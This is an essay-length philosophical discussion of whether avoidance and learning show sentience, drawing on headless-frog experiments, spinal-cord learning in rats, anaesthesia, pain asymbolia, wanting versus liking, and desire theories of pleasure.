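The case for pain in newborns rests mostly on their having brains like ours, but much harm avoidance continues without a brain. A frog with no head will wipe acid off its skin, and the lower part of a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can learn to hold a leg where it won't get a shock. Every argument from behaviour to feeling depends on knowing how much avoidance to expect from a creature without feeling. These animals show how much to expect, if nothing in them feels anything.

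### Pflüger's frogs

Physiologists in the 1850s mostly explained a headless frog's movements as reflexes. They thought the spinal cord contained ready-made mechanisms that the mind sets off in a whole animal and that a touch on the skin can set off in a headless one. The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger disagreed, arguing in his book *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (The Sensory Functions of the Spinal Cord of Vertebrates, 1853) that the cord feels and wills just as the brain does.

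He didn't think that a movement's usefulness proved awareness, since a process can serve a purpose without any. He proposed a stricter test, which was whether the animal changes its movement when it stops working. A mechanism, once triggered, runs through its usual movements whether or not they still achieve anything, but an animal makes a willed movement for the sake of a result, so it will drop one that fails and try another.

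Pflüger collected several hundred large frogs from around Berlin. He cut off their heads below the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain, and put a drop of acetic acid on the inside of one thigh, just above the knee. The frog bent that leg, stretched out the other, and brushed the acid off with the back of its toes. He saw this 40 or 50 times, always with the same result.

Then he took another headless frog, amputated the lower part of the leg so that the frog could not wipe with that foot, and put acid on the same spot. At first the stump made the same movement as before. The frog then became restless, and quite often it found another way to remove the acid. It stretched out the irritated leg, bent the other leg across and wiped the spot with the sole of that foot. Sometimes it bent the thigh far enough to rub the acid off against its own flank.

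Some frogs never managed to wipe the irritated thigh with their good foot, as Pflüger thought one should expect of a voluntary movement. When a frog seemed to be failing, he pressed its good foot against the thigh, without touching the acid, and let go. The frog would then bring the foot to the irritated spot and wipe it.

He anticipated the objection that the amputated frog could not remove the acid straight away, so the acid acted for longer, and this stronger stimulus might trigger further reflexes. To test this, he kept putting fresh acid on frogs that still had both feet. They went on wiping with the same foot until the skin was numb.

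This control is reasonable but incomplete. A frog that still had both feet wiped off some of the acid with each movement, while the amputated frog's irritation continued without a break. A mechanism that makes one movement after another until the irritation stops would do everything Pflüger saw. His test would count that mechanism as willing because the test depends on the assumption that a mechanism can't respond to the results of its own actions, but thermostats do this.

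### Lotze, Lewes and Huxley

The philosopher Hermann Lotze had already argued that useful movements don't need a mind behind them. His example was coughing, which can clear an object from the windpipe, though someone asked how to remove it would probably think of surgery first. Pflüger quoted this passage and replied that one useful movement can be involuntary without all of them being so. He was right, but he still had to show that the frog's wiping was different from a cough.

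Headless frogs can cope with situations they are unlikely ever to have met, which is a problem for Lotze's reply to the amputation experiment. Lotze argued that the frog's nervous system had learned its movements while the frog still had a brain, as Klein (2016) describes in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*. In *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), the English biologist T. H. Huxley described what happens when an experimenter holds the irritated leg out at a right angle to the body. The other leg gradually rises to the same odd position until it can rub the acid away. Huxley called this solving a problem that a frog's ordinary life could not have presented.

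Lotze's reply is more convincing as an answer to the switch of feet. Pflüger himself reported that headless frogs with both legs sometimes used one foot and sometimes the other to clean the same patch of skin, at least on some parts of the leg. A frog's spinal cord could therefore already produce wiping with the opposite foot, so the amputated frog did not have to invent the movement.

Pflüger's main ally in Britain was George Henry Lewes, a literary critic and philosopher who also did physiology. Lewes repeated the experiments and took the choice of means to an end as the sign of sensation and will. He was confident that he could find in a headless frog any behaviour taken to show feeling in a whole one. He argued that either headless frogs feel, or behaviour gives us no reason to think that whole frogs or other people do.

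Huxley more or less accepted the second option. His 1874 lecture *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. Huxley agreed that a headless frog's movements were purposive but denied that purposive movement shows consciousness in any animal, including humans.

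Huxley still held that only the brain produces consciousness, and his evidence came from people with spinal injuries. If something irritates the foot of a man whose spinal cord is badly damaged halfway down, the leg draws up violently. The man feels nothing and can't stop it. In a passage that The Spectator printed in November 1874, Huxley inferred that if a man's spinal cord is not conscious, a frog's probably isn't either.

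The injured man's case is good evidence that a leg can pull away from harm without the man feeling it, but much weaker evidence that nothing feels it. He speaks with his brain, which can't receive messages from the lower cord, so he would give the same report whether or not the cord had feelings of its own. Huxley conceded that logic could not refute someone who believed the cord was conscious, but he thought we should treat what never appears as if it did not exist.

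Klein thinks no experiment could have settled the dispute. William James complained in 1890 that the same facts let one side "level up" and the other "level down" indefinitely. Physiologists eventually sided with Huxley because research into reflex mechanisms was flourishing. By 1911, a Harvard laboratory manual for students stated, with no real argument, that purposive movements need not be intended.

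Klein is right that the frogs could not prove either side's case. But Lewes's dilemma works only if a headless frog matches a whole one in every behaviour that might count as evidence of feeling, and their behaviour differs. A frog that has lost its whole brain, including the medulla, stays on its back when placed there. Even a frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain, sits still until disturbed and won't feed itself. Someone could therefore treat the behaviours that only the whole frog shows as evidence that it feels. That inference might be wrong, but Lewes's dilemma doesn't rule it out.

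### Frogs in slowly heated water

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found another such difference in 1869. He put frogs in water and heated it gradually. By Lewes's account, a whole frog became uneasy at about 25°C, struggled harder and harder to get out, and died at about 42°C. A brainless frog sat quietly through the same rise in temperature and never tried to escape. (The popular story of the frog that lets itself boil leaves out the fact that the frog had no brain.)

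This seems to count against Pflüger's view. If the spinal cord feels pain, it is odd that a headless frog responds to a drop of acid but not to its whole body being cooked. Lewes answered that a frog without a brain might lose its sensitivity to temperature but keep its other sensations.

*Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, a reply to Lewes, offered a simpler explanation. Slowly warming water is a very slight stimulus and sulphuric acid is a very strong one, so it is not surprising that the spinal cord responds only to the acid. The reply also mentioned that frogs reacted less to chemicals, or not at all, in the later stages of heating, so the heat seems to have been disabling the reflexes themselves.

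If so, the brainless frog's stillness is little evidence of whether it felt anything, for the same reason that a paralysed baby's stillness during surgery was little evidence. The experiment does show that a spinal cord needs a fairly sharp trigger to respond. A frog with a brain can respond to a harm that builds up slowly and leave while its reflexes still work well enough.

### Rats that learn below the cut

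Pflüger's frogs used movements that their cords could already produce. Learning is a harder test, because the animal has to change what it does as a result of what has happened to it. In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge reported that headless cockroaches and locusts could learn to keep a leg raised if they got a shock whenever it hung down. Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, adapted the method to rats. The experiment goes like this:

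1. A surgeon cuts through the rat's spinal cord at the second thoracic vertebra, near the top of the back. The hind legs keep their connections with the lower cord, but nothing passes between the lower cord and the brain.
2. The next day, the rat lies in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. The researchers tape a wire to one paw, above a dish of salt water. When the leg hangs down, the tip of the wire touches the water and completes a circuit.
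3. For one rat, the "master", the closed circuit turns on a shock to a muscle at the front of the lower leg. The shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the wire out of the water and turns the shock off.
4. A second rat, the "yoked" one, gets a shock whenever the master does and for just as long, whatever its own leg is doing.
5. This continues for 30 minutes.

The yoked rat serves as a control because shocks might change how a leg moves without any learning. Both rats get the same shocks, but only the master rat's shocks depend on the position of its leg.

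The researchers measure how long the leg stays up each time it bends. For each minute, they calculate

response duration = (60 − seconds in the water) / (number of bends + 1)

A leg that bends 11 times in a minute and spends 12 seconds in the water scores 48/12, or 4 seconds. A leg that bends once and spends 2 seconds in the water scores 58/2, or 29 seconds.

Hansen, Faw and colleagues (2016), in *Sparing of Descending Axons Rescues Interneuron Plasticity in the Lumbar Cord*, ran this comparison with eight master rats and eight yoked ones. Over the half-hour, the masters held the leg up for an average of 37.05 seconds at a time, compared with 6.51 seconds for the yoked rats. Only the masters' times rose steadily during the session.

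The choice of measure matters because the psychologist Russell Church and a colleague objected to earlier versions of the experiment, pointing out that a machine could produce a difference between master and yoked animals. Suppose that each shock kicks the leg up and the leg then sinks at a variable speed. The master's leg is shocked as soon as it reaches the water. The yoked rat's leg is shocked only when the master's is, so it may reach the water first and stay there until the master's leg comes down. The master will therefore spend less time in the water even if neither animal has learned anything.

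Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, explain why Church's mechanical explanation can't account for their results. The masters held each bend for longer than their partners did. If the effect were mechanical, a master would bend its leg more often than its partner, and each bend should if anything be shorter. Very strong shocks did produce the mechanical pattern that Church predicted, and very weak ones soon stopped having much effect, so the learning appears only at intensities in between.

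### The later test and the timing of the shock

An effect that vanishes when the training stops would hardly count as learning, so Grau, Huie and colleagues (2014), in *Metaplasticity and behavior*, checked whether the effect lasted. They adjusted the current so that every rat's leg bent with equal force, and set the wire to the same depth for each. Then they tested three groups with shocks that the rats could control: former masters, former yoked rats and rats that had never been shocked. The former masters learned faster than the rats that had never been shocked, so some effect of their training had lasted.

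The former yoked rats didn't learn at all. They bent their legs more often than any other group, so they had plenty of chances to learn, but they never began holding the leg up for longer. Six minutes of uncontrollable shocks is enough to block this learning for up to two days, even if the shocks are to the other leg or the tail. Grau and colleagues compare this with learned helplessness, in which whole animals fail to learn to avoid shocks after a spell of shocks they could not control. A length of spinal cord can therefore show something very similar to a condition that psychologists have long used as a model of depression, and that is tempting to describe as giving up.

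The master rat learns to keep its leg up because of the start of each shock, and any relief when the shock stops has no detectable effect on learning. The researchers tested this by varying the timing. When they delayed both the start and the end of each shock by a tenth of a second, the rats did not learn. The rats learned less well when they delayed only the start, and as well as ever when they delayed only the end. Grau and colleagues conclude that "escape learning" is the wrong name for this.

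They suggest that nerves signalling the leg's angle become linked to the shock that always arrives at that angle. As the leg sinks towards that angle, those signals make the muscle contract, and the leg stays up for longer. A yoked rat may be shocked at any angle, so no consistent link can form.

The newest work makes this learning look even simpler. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, report that the rats need the spinal cord to learn the response, but not to maintain it. When the researchers removed the part of the cord needed for learning after training, the leg stayed bent. It relaxed when they used curare to block the junction between nerve and muscle, so at least some of the "memory" was in the leg.

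### What a spinal cord cannot learn

This learning is narrow compared with a whole rat's. An experimenter can train a rat with a brain to perform many actions for many rewards, such as pressing a bar for food. In the spinal rat, the shock already makes the leg bend, and training only strengthens and prolongs that response. The same shock can't be used to train the leg to stay straight, and other rewards and punishments don't work in place of the shock.

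Learning in a severed cord is also limited by timing. Delaying the start of the shock by a tenth of a second is enough to disrupt it. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, can link events across much longer gaps, and can store a map of a place or a record of what happened where and when. A whole animal can also learn to act for a particular result and change its behaviour when the result stops being worth having, but nobody has shown anything like this in a severed cord.

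Grau and colleagues are wary of treating this as a difference in kind. They note that much of what whole animals learn also builds on existing tendencies, and that the cord and brain use many of the same chemical processes. Severed cords can also learn that one stimulus predicts another. They learn less about a signal that previously had no consequence or that appears alongside a more noticeable one. Psychologists usually explain both effects by attention.

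### How little learned avoidance needs

Learning to avoid harm doesn't even require a spinal cord. One simple rule for it, which computer scientists use in many forms, is

V_new = V + a(r − V)

Here V is a number stored for an action, such as letting the leg hang down. The outcome, r, is −1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. The learning rate, a, sets how far each outcome moves the stored number. With a = 0.5, every shock moves it halfway from where it was to −1:

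| Shock | V before | r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Third | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.875 |

Suppose the system stores a second number for keeping the leg up, which also starts at 0 and stays there because no shock follows. If the system always picks the action with the higher number, it will avoid the harm after a single shock. It gets the second and third shocks only if something, such as gravity, pulls the leg down.

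This is learned avoidance by any ordinary definition, yet it takes only two stored numbers and a comparison, which a basic calculator could handle. Nothing about the number −1 makes it unpleasant. If we add 1 to every outcome and every stored number, so that a shock counts as 0 and safety as 1, the system makes exactly the same choices but now looks like it is seeking a reward.

The rule shows that an animal with no feelings would very probably be able to learn to avoid a repeated harm, though it isn't meant to describe what happens in a rat's spinal cord. The likelihood ratio for this behaviour is therefore close to 1, and learned avoidance should carry very little weight by itself on DeGrazia's list of markers.

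### Patients who move under anaesthetic

People can produce this kind of behaviour apparently without feeling anything, even with the brain and spinal cord still connected. Anaesthetists rate the strength of an inhaled anaesthetic by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon makes the first cut. The other half do move, and may pull a limb away, but they normally report afterwards that they felt nothing. With the common modern gases, people stop responding to speech at well under half that concentration.

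Experiments on animals suggest why anaesthesia stops responsiveness before it stops movement. In 1993, Antognini and Schwartz arranged the circulation of goats so that the anaesthetic isoflurane reached the brain but largely bypassed the rest of the body. Stopping the goats from moving in response to a painful clamp took a concentration of about 2.9%, compared with about 1.2% when the gas reached the whole body. Rampil and colleagues found that removing a rat's forebrain did not change the concentration needed, and Rampil later found the same after cutting the connection between the brain and spinal cord. Anaesthetics seem to stop this movement largely by acting on the spinal cord, while their effect on consciousness depends on the brain.

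An anaesthetist therefore can't treat a twitch at the first cut as proof that the patient is in pain.

But these drugs also block memory, so a patient who says afterwards that she felt nothing may have felt something and forgotten it. In some studies, researchers used a tight cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm, and a small minority of patients who seemed unconscious squeezed a hand when asked. So some patients who move during surgery may be aware of it. Huxley's injured man is better evidence because he is awake and can say at the time that he feels nothing in his leg.

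### Might the cord feel something of its own?

Someone who takes avoidance seriously as evidence of feeling can still agree with Pflüger that the severed cord feels. Grau and colleagues state that their spinal rats perceive no pain, because the surgery cuts the fibres that carry signals up to the brain, but this follows only if pain needs a brain. The cases of the injured man and the anaesthetised patient do not rule out a separate feeling in the cord, since neither person could report it.

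Lewes thought that Huxley's argument from brain injuries was no better. People lose consciousness when certain parts of the brain fail, but they also stop breathing when the medulla fails, and nobody concludes that the medulla can breathe without lungs. The comparison shows that the brain might need help from other organs. It gives no reason to think that a spinal cord could feel without a brain, since lungs can't breathe without a medulla either.

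Any positive reason to think the cord feels has to come from what it does, and this leads to consequences that are hard to accept. If avoiding harm and learning from it are good evidence of feeling, they are also evidence of feeling in a calculator running the rule above. If they are good evidence only in living tissue, every healthy person presumably contains a second subject, which suffers when the person touches a hot stove and cannot tell us. Pflüger accepted such consequences. He held that a kitten with a severed cord has two souls, one in the front half that cries and scratches and another in the back half that feels and wills separately.

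None of this is contradictory, and it is hard to rule out a small probability that the spinal cord feels something. But the behaviour does little to raise that probability, because nerves and muscles are already enough to explain it. The definition claim doesn't depend on whether the cord feels anything.

### Looking for what a cord cannot do

Defenders of animal sentience more often accept that spinal cords feel nothing, and conclude only that simple behaviour, such as pulling a leg away, wiping off acid or learning to avoid a repeated shock, is poor evidence of pain. Behaviour that a spinal cord can't produce without a brain may be much better evidence. Mason and Lavery, who write about pain in fish, test proposed markers of pain by checking whether unconscious systems also show them.

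This seems the right response, and the limits of spinal learning suggest what stronger evidence would look like. An animal might learn an arbitrary action to avoid a harm, remember the harm after a long gap, or put up with more of it when the reward is larger. The last of these, a motivational trade-off, is harder to explain by a fixed link between a leg's position and a shock.

One problem with the strategy is that researchers keep discovering that a cord can do things they thought it couldn't. In the 1960s most psychologists would have said that a cord can't learn from consequences, and a cord may fail a test today only because nobody has found the right way to train it.

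The other problem would remain even if the list were final. If a spinal cord can't do something, the task needs more than a cord, but what it needs might be extra processing without feeling. Blindsight, in which people respond to things they report not seeing, is far beyond a spinal cord's abilities. A good marker of sentience therefore also has to be something a whole human brain can't do when the person feels nothing.

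## People in whom sensation, wanting and feeling come apart

People, unlike frogs and spinal cords, can report what they feel. After certain brain injuries, people say they are in pain but do nothing about it. In some experiments, people work for something, or drink more of it, without reporting any pleasure. These cases separate three things that normally occur together: a bodily sensation, a motive to get or avoid something, and a feeling of pleasantness or unpleasantness. Defenders of the feeling-based account need to know which of these matters for sentience.

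### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

In 1928 the Viennese doctors Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. When they pricked her palm, she smiled, flinched a little, said it hurt, and held the hand out further. They called the condition pain asymbolia, because she seemed to feel the pain without grasping what it meant.

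Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six more patients, each with damage to one side of the brain. Their basic senses worked, but they didn't withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body and showed little or no emotion. All six ignored threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. They seemed unconcerned about all this and unable to learn to escape or protect themselves.

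The philosopher Nikola Grahek made these cases well known in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001). He argued that ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation of where and how something hurts and an unpleasantness that moves us to act. Asymbolia patients have only the sensation. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) describes a proposed mechanism in which the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, supplies the unpleasantness, and damage to the posterior insula, a region deep inside the cortex, stops the brain from joining that unpleasantness to the sensation.

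Colin Klein (not the Klein who wrote about decapitated frogs) thinks these patients feel normal pain but have stopped caring about their bodies, so the pain no longer gives them a reason to do anything. They ignore threats as well as pinpricks, and a missing part of pain wouldn't explain why someone ignores a raised fist.

David Bain combined the two views in *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014). He agrees with Klein that the patients no longer care about their bodies, but thinks this changes the pain itself. On his view, an ordinary pain presents an injury as bad for the person who has it. Someone who doesn't care about her body can still feel the injury, but it no longer seems bad to her, so the pain isn't unpleasant.

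Grahek and Bain take these cases to show that a person can have the sensation of pain without the unpleasantness. Klein, as Bain reads him, thinks the pain is still unpleasant but the patient fails to respond to it. This is harder to believe when the patient smiles and offers her hand, though a smile is not conclusive.

### Whether the patients are in pain at all

Griffith and Kind (2024), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Not Pain*, deny that these patients have been shown to feel pain. They think Grahek's reading contradicts itself, because if pain consists of a sensation and an unpleasant part, the sensation alone can't be pain. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that pain may be like a biological species, whose members usually share a cluster of features but don't each need all of them. Humans normally have kidneys, for example, but someone who lives on dialysis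 without them is still human.

Whether we call the remaining sensation "pain" matters little here, because the feeling-based account is about whether the sensation feels bad.

Griffith and Kind's doubts about the evidence are more serious. Grahek relied on six papers, each about a few patients, and many of the patients had aphasia, which makes it hard to speak or understand speech. In 1948, Rubins and Friedman described two patients who kept saying that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Schilder and Stengel's patient said she didn't know what one prick was, and wondered whether the pain was in her heart.

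Duval and Klein accept that the cases are rare and the reports ambiguous. They reply that some patients without aphasia did describe their experiences as pain, and that researchers got some admission of pain from nearly everyone. They also point to the much more common experience of patients given morphine, who often say for a while that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. These reports are less reliable because the patients are heavily drugged, but they make it more plausible that pain can lose its unpleasantness.

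If it can, consciously feeling an injury is not enough for sentience in the narrow sense. If all of a creature's experiences were like an asymbolia patient's pain, it would be in the same position as the blob Smithies imagines. The patients are still sentient, since nobody has shown that they lost all their other pleasures and displeasures.

Things can also be unpleasant without being painful. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2007) imagines a torturer who carefully avoids causing anything that strictly counts as pain. She makes her victims wear itchy wool sweaters and won't let them scratch, feeds them rotten food, and holds their heads under water. Nobody would excuse her because itching, nausea and breathlessness aren't pain. Heathwood concludes that a moral rule against inflicting pain is really about unpleasantness. Unpleasantness also seems to be what is missing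 in asymbolia.

### Pain behaviour without reported pain

Asymbolia gives some support to the evidence claim. Patients who stop minding pain also stop protecting themselves, and Berthier and colleagues found that they could not learn to protect themselves. People may need unpleasant feelings for the more flexible kinds of self-protection. But the brain damage might have destroyed the feeling and the behaviour separately, and on Klein's reading, patients may not have lost the feeling at all.

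Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020) described the opposite pattern in four people with epilepsy. Their seizures made them behave as if they were in pain, but they were fully alert and reported no pain. Electrodes inside the brain located the seizures in and around the posterior insula, where damage most often causes asymbolia.

A human brain can therefore produce pain behaviour in someone who is awake and says nothing hurts. Seizures are an unusual cause, so this doesn't mean healthy animals often show pain behaviour without feeling pain. The patients may also have felt something unpleasant that they wouldn't have called pain.

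A stroke patient seems to have had an experience of that kind. Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler (1999), in *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion*, used a laser to heat the skin of a 57-year-old man. On the affected side he couldn't say what the feeling was like or exactly where it was, but he found it clearly unpleasant and wanted to avoid it. Duval and Klein note that many readers think he simply had a pain he couldn't locate well. Even if those readers are right, someone can know that a feeling is bad while knowing very little else about it.

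### Working for morphine that felt like nothing

Wanting something and enjoying it can also occur separately. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, studied five volunteers who had previously injected heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection into a muscle by pressing a lever 3,000 times, which would take 50 minutes at one press a second. A light came on briefly after every 100 presses.

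Each dose, or a placebo, was available for a week. The researchers also asked the volunteers how much they liked the drug, whether they could detect it and what they thought it was, and measured their euphoria with a questionnaire.

| Injection | Volunteers who kept working for it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The group did not keep working | The baseline for comparison |
| 3.75 mg of morphine | 4 of 5 | No different from placebo |
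| 7.5 or 15 mg | 5 of 5 | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | 5 of 5 | They liked it and identified it as "dope" |

Four of the volunteers kept working for the lowest dose of morphine, 3.75 mg, but gave up on the placebo, even though their answers did not distinguish the two. If they had been working only for a pleasure they could report, they should have given up on the morphine too.

The experiment had only five volunteers, so its questionnaires could easily have missed a small effect. The morphine might have made someone slightly more comfortable without making him feel drugged, and the questions may not have covered that. So the experiment doesn't prove that the low dose produced no pleasure, but it does show that people will do a surprising amount of work for a drug whose effects they cannot tell from a placebo's.

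People also seem more willing to give up a low dose than a high one for another reward. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let people work for either morphine or an alternative reward. When the value of the alternative was raised to $2 for each completed set of responses, people worked less for the lowest dose that each of them would work for, but not for the highest.

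### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from "liking". He often puts the words in quotation marks because he uses them for brain processes that may or may not be felt. "Wanting" makes a reward attractive and gets an animal to pursue it. "Liking" is the immediate positive reaction to the reward itself. We usually want what we like, but not always. *Wanting and liking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of sexual desire, which people typically develop before they have had sex.

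Berridge measures "liking" in rats by their facial reactions. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue and licks its lips, while a bitter taste makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies react in similar ways. Researchers can therefore measure how an animal reacts to food separately from whether it seeks the food out.

In rats, the desire for food can decrease or increase without a matching change in signs of pleasure. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, will starve beside a pile of food unless someone feeds them. But when sugar water is in their mouths, their facial reactions are as positive as those of other rats. Electrical stimulation of part of the hypothalamus can make a rat eat greedily without making its reactions to the taste any more positive, and if anything the rat gapes more, which is a sign of dislike.

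In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge reported that rats could want something they had only ever disliked. They trained rats to expect a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea whenever a lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. Then they gave the rats drugs that made their bodies need salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they could discover that salt now tasted good.

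These findings show that one brain process can make an animal pursue a reward while another produces its reaction to getting it, so pursuit alone is weak evidence of enjoyment. They don't show that the rats' wanting was unfelt, since a craving can feel intense even when the thing craved gives no pleasure.

### Taste reactions without a forebrain

The rats' faces aren't a direct measure of pleasure either. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut through rats' brains at the midbrain, which disconnected the forebrain from everything below. The forebrain includes the cortex, the limbic structures and the hypothalamus. The rats didn't look for food, so the researchers had to feed them by tube. But when something sweet or bitter touched their tongues, they made much the same faces as normal rats.

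Their reactions even changed with hunger. When short of food, they swallowed tastes that they rejected when full. Their learning was more limited. A normal rat that falls ill after an unfamiliar taste later rejects that taste, but these rats kept accepting it.

In the 1970s, the physiologist Jacob Steiner found that babies born without most of the forebrain also make different faces in response to sweet and bitter tastes. So the lower brain can produce an expression of delight or disgust, and adjust it to the body's needs, without the regions that most scientists think human feeling depends on. Someone could reply that the lower brain has feelings of its own, as Pflüger argued the spinal cord does. The lower brain is a better candidate for feeling than the spinal cord, but facial expressions alone don't show whether it feels anything.

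These facial reactions are more informative in an intact rat, because the forebrain also influences them. For example, learning can turn a positive reaction into a negative one, which it didn't do in the rats with disconnected forebrains. But this is evidence about the processes that produce the reactions, and those processes might still be unfelt. Berridge accepts this, which is partly why he uses the quotation marks.

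### Faces too brief to notice

Rats can't report whether they feel their "liking", so Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger looked for an unfelt reaction in people (*Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, 2005). In their first study, 39 students rated how thirsty they were and then judged whether neutral faces on a screen were male or female. Each one hid another face, shown just before it for 16 milliseconds. The eight hidden faces in each student's main test were all happy, all neutral or all angry.

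The students then rated their mood and arousal and helped themselves to a lemon-lime drink, some doing the ratings first and others the drink. The researchers secretly weighed how much they poured and drank. The hidden faces made a large difference to how much thirsty students poured and drank. The figures here are estimates for a student one standard deviation thirstier than average.

| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
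|---|---|---|---|
| Poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Drank | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after hidden happy faces as after hidden angry ones. Their mood was slightly worse after the happy faces, but the difference was well within chance. In a later test, students picked out the hidden faces 51.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty.

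In a second study, 29 students took one sip and rated the drink. Among those who rated it straight away, thirsty students would pay about 38 cents a can after seeing happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted to drink more after happy faces, but they did not find the drink more delicious, and the faces had no detectable effect on any of their 20 mood ratings.

This looks more like unconscious "wanting" than unconscious "liking", since a student wants more of the drink without finding it tastier. *What is an unconscious emotion* (Berridge and Winkielman, 2003) had described such effects as unconscious "liking".

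### Unfelt, or felt and not reported?

The psychologist Gerald Clore has argued that emotions are never unconscious, because an emotion has to be felt. He and Stanley Colcombe proposed that hidden faces influence people by activating ideas. A smile might make the thought of something good come to mind more easily, and the student then applies that thought to the drink. If so, the students had a thought they hadn't noticed rather than an unfelt feeling or desire.

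Winkielman and colleagues reply that if the faces had prompted a thought of goodness, it should have affected whatever the students judged first. But the faces did not change ratings of mood, even when students gave those first, or ratings of deliciousness. Thirst strengthened the effect, but hunger did not, which fits better with the faces changing how attractive a drink was than with their prompting a general thought of something good.

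Another possibility is that the students felt something the researchers didn't ask about. A brief attraction to the drink might not count as a mood, and someone may not notice it unless asked about it directly. Winkielman and colleagues concede that they may have missed a change in mood, but they think this unlikely because the reaction was strong enough to alter how much people drank. That argument is weak, because drinking might be a more sensitive measure than a rating scale.

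Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, repeated part of the experiment with 50 students, some of whom saw the emotional faces for long enough to notice them. Overall, students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). The effect on how much they poured was weaker. Thirst again strengthened the effect on drinking, and mood again showed no change.

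Students who saw only hidden faces drank about 34 ml after happy ones and 27 ml after angry ones. In the first study, the estimated difference for people of average thirst was similar, at 9 ml, but not statistically significant. The researchers found no reliable difference between hidden and visible faces, so their main result combines both groups. They call the conclusion that the faces left feelings unchanged "very tentative", and say that establishing it would take much larger samples and evidence for the absence of an effect.

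The replication came from the same laboratory, and others have doubts about this whole line of research. Schimmack (2021), in *Unconscious Emotions*, found suspiciously neat results in the 1993 experiments by Murphy and Zajonc that helped to establish the method. He also estimated that studies of this general kind had only a 13% chance of producing a significant result, yet 90% of the published results were significant, which suggests that researchers left out many failures. His own attempts with hidden pictures of beautiful beaches and dirty toilets failed, and he couldn't show smiles on his computers without people noticing them.

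The drinking study isn't the target of Schimmack's criticism, but it used the same method with small groups, and its effects appeared only in the first round of emotional faces, so it is weak support for unfelt desire. The morphine experiment is somewhat better evidence because it doesn't rely on keeping people from consciously seeing something, but it had only five volunteers.

### What the account has to require

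The claim about how to define sentience doesn't depend on how often desire occurs without feeling. Suppose one of Lamb's volunteers really did press a lever 3,000 times to get an injection he wanted, though it made no difference to how he felt. A creature whose whole life was like that would be no more sentient than DeGrazia's self-driving car.

So wanting and avoiding can't be enough for sentience by themselves. Wanting pleasure is enough only if "pleasure" means something felt, and then the feeling, rather than the wanting, is what makes a being sentient.

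The evidence claim depends on how often people and animals pursue things without feeling anything, but the human experiments are too few and too small to show how often this happens. They do suggest that researchers should look for more than effort, because even the low dose of morphine produced effort.

### Is pleasure just a sensation someone wants?

Some philosophers think pleasantness can't be separated from wanting. On their view, a sensation is pleasant because the person having it wants it. A massage, the warmth of the sun and the taste of beer are all pleasant, but they don't seem to share any single feeling. According to Heathwood, they are alike in that we want to be feeling them. The view also explains why pleasant and unpleasant are opposites, since wanting to feel something is the opposite of wanting not to.

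Heathwood refines the idea with examples. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't pleasant. So the person must want the sensation for its own sake. A man who longs for the Froot Loops cereal of his childhood may get exactly the taste he wanted and find it horribly sweet. So he must want the particular sensation he is having, while he is having it. Heathwood's definition is roughly this:

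A sensation is pleasant at a given time if and only if the person having it wants, at that time and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring.

An unpleasant sensation is one that the person wants not to be occurring, in the same way. Asymbolia fits this account well. If the patient doesn't want the sensation to stop, it isn't unpleasant.

The morphine volunteers don't refute Heathwood's theory either, because they wanted an injection, and the theory is about wanting a sensation one already has. By "desire" he means favouring something, or giving it "a mental thumbs up", and a person can be driven to press a lever without favouring anything in that sense. The volunteers may have been a little like Quinn's man with the urge to turn on radios.

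The experiment with hidden faces is harder for the desire theory to explain. The philosopher Richard Brandt held a version of the theory in which an experience is pleasant if it makes a person want it to continue. Thirsty students wanted more of the drink after being shown hidden happy faces but did not find it more delicious, so if the result is sound, Brandt's version looks wrong. Heathwood can reply that wanting another sip is different from favouring the taste in one's mouth now.

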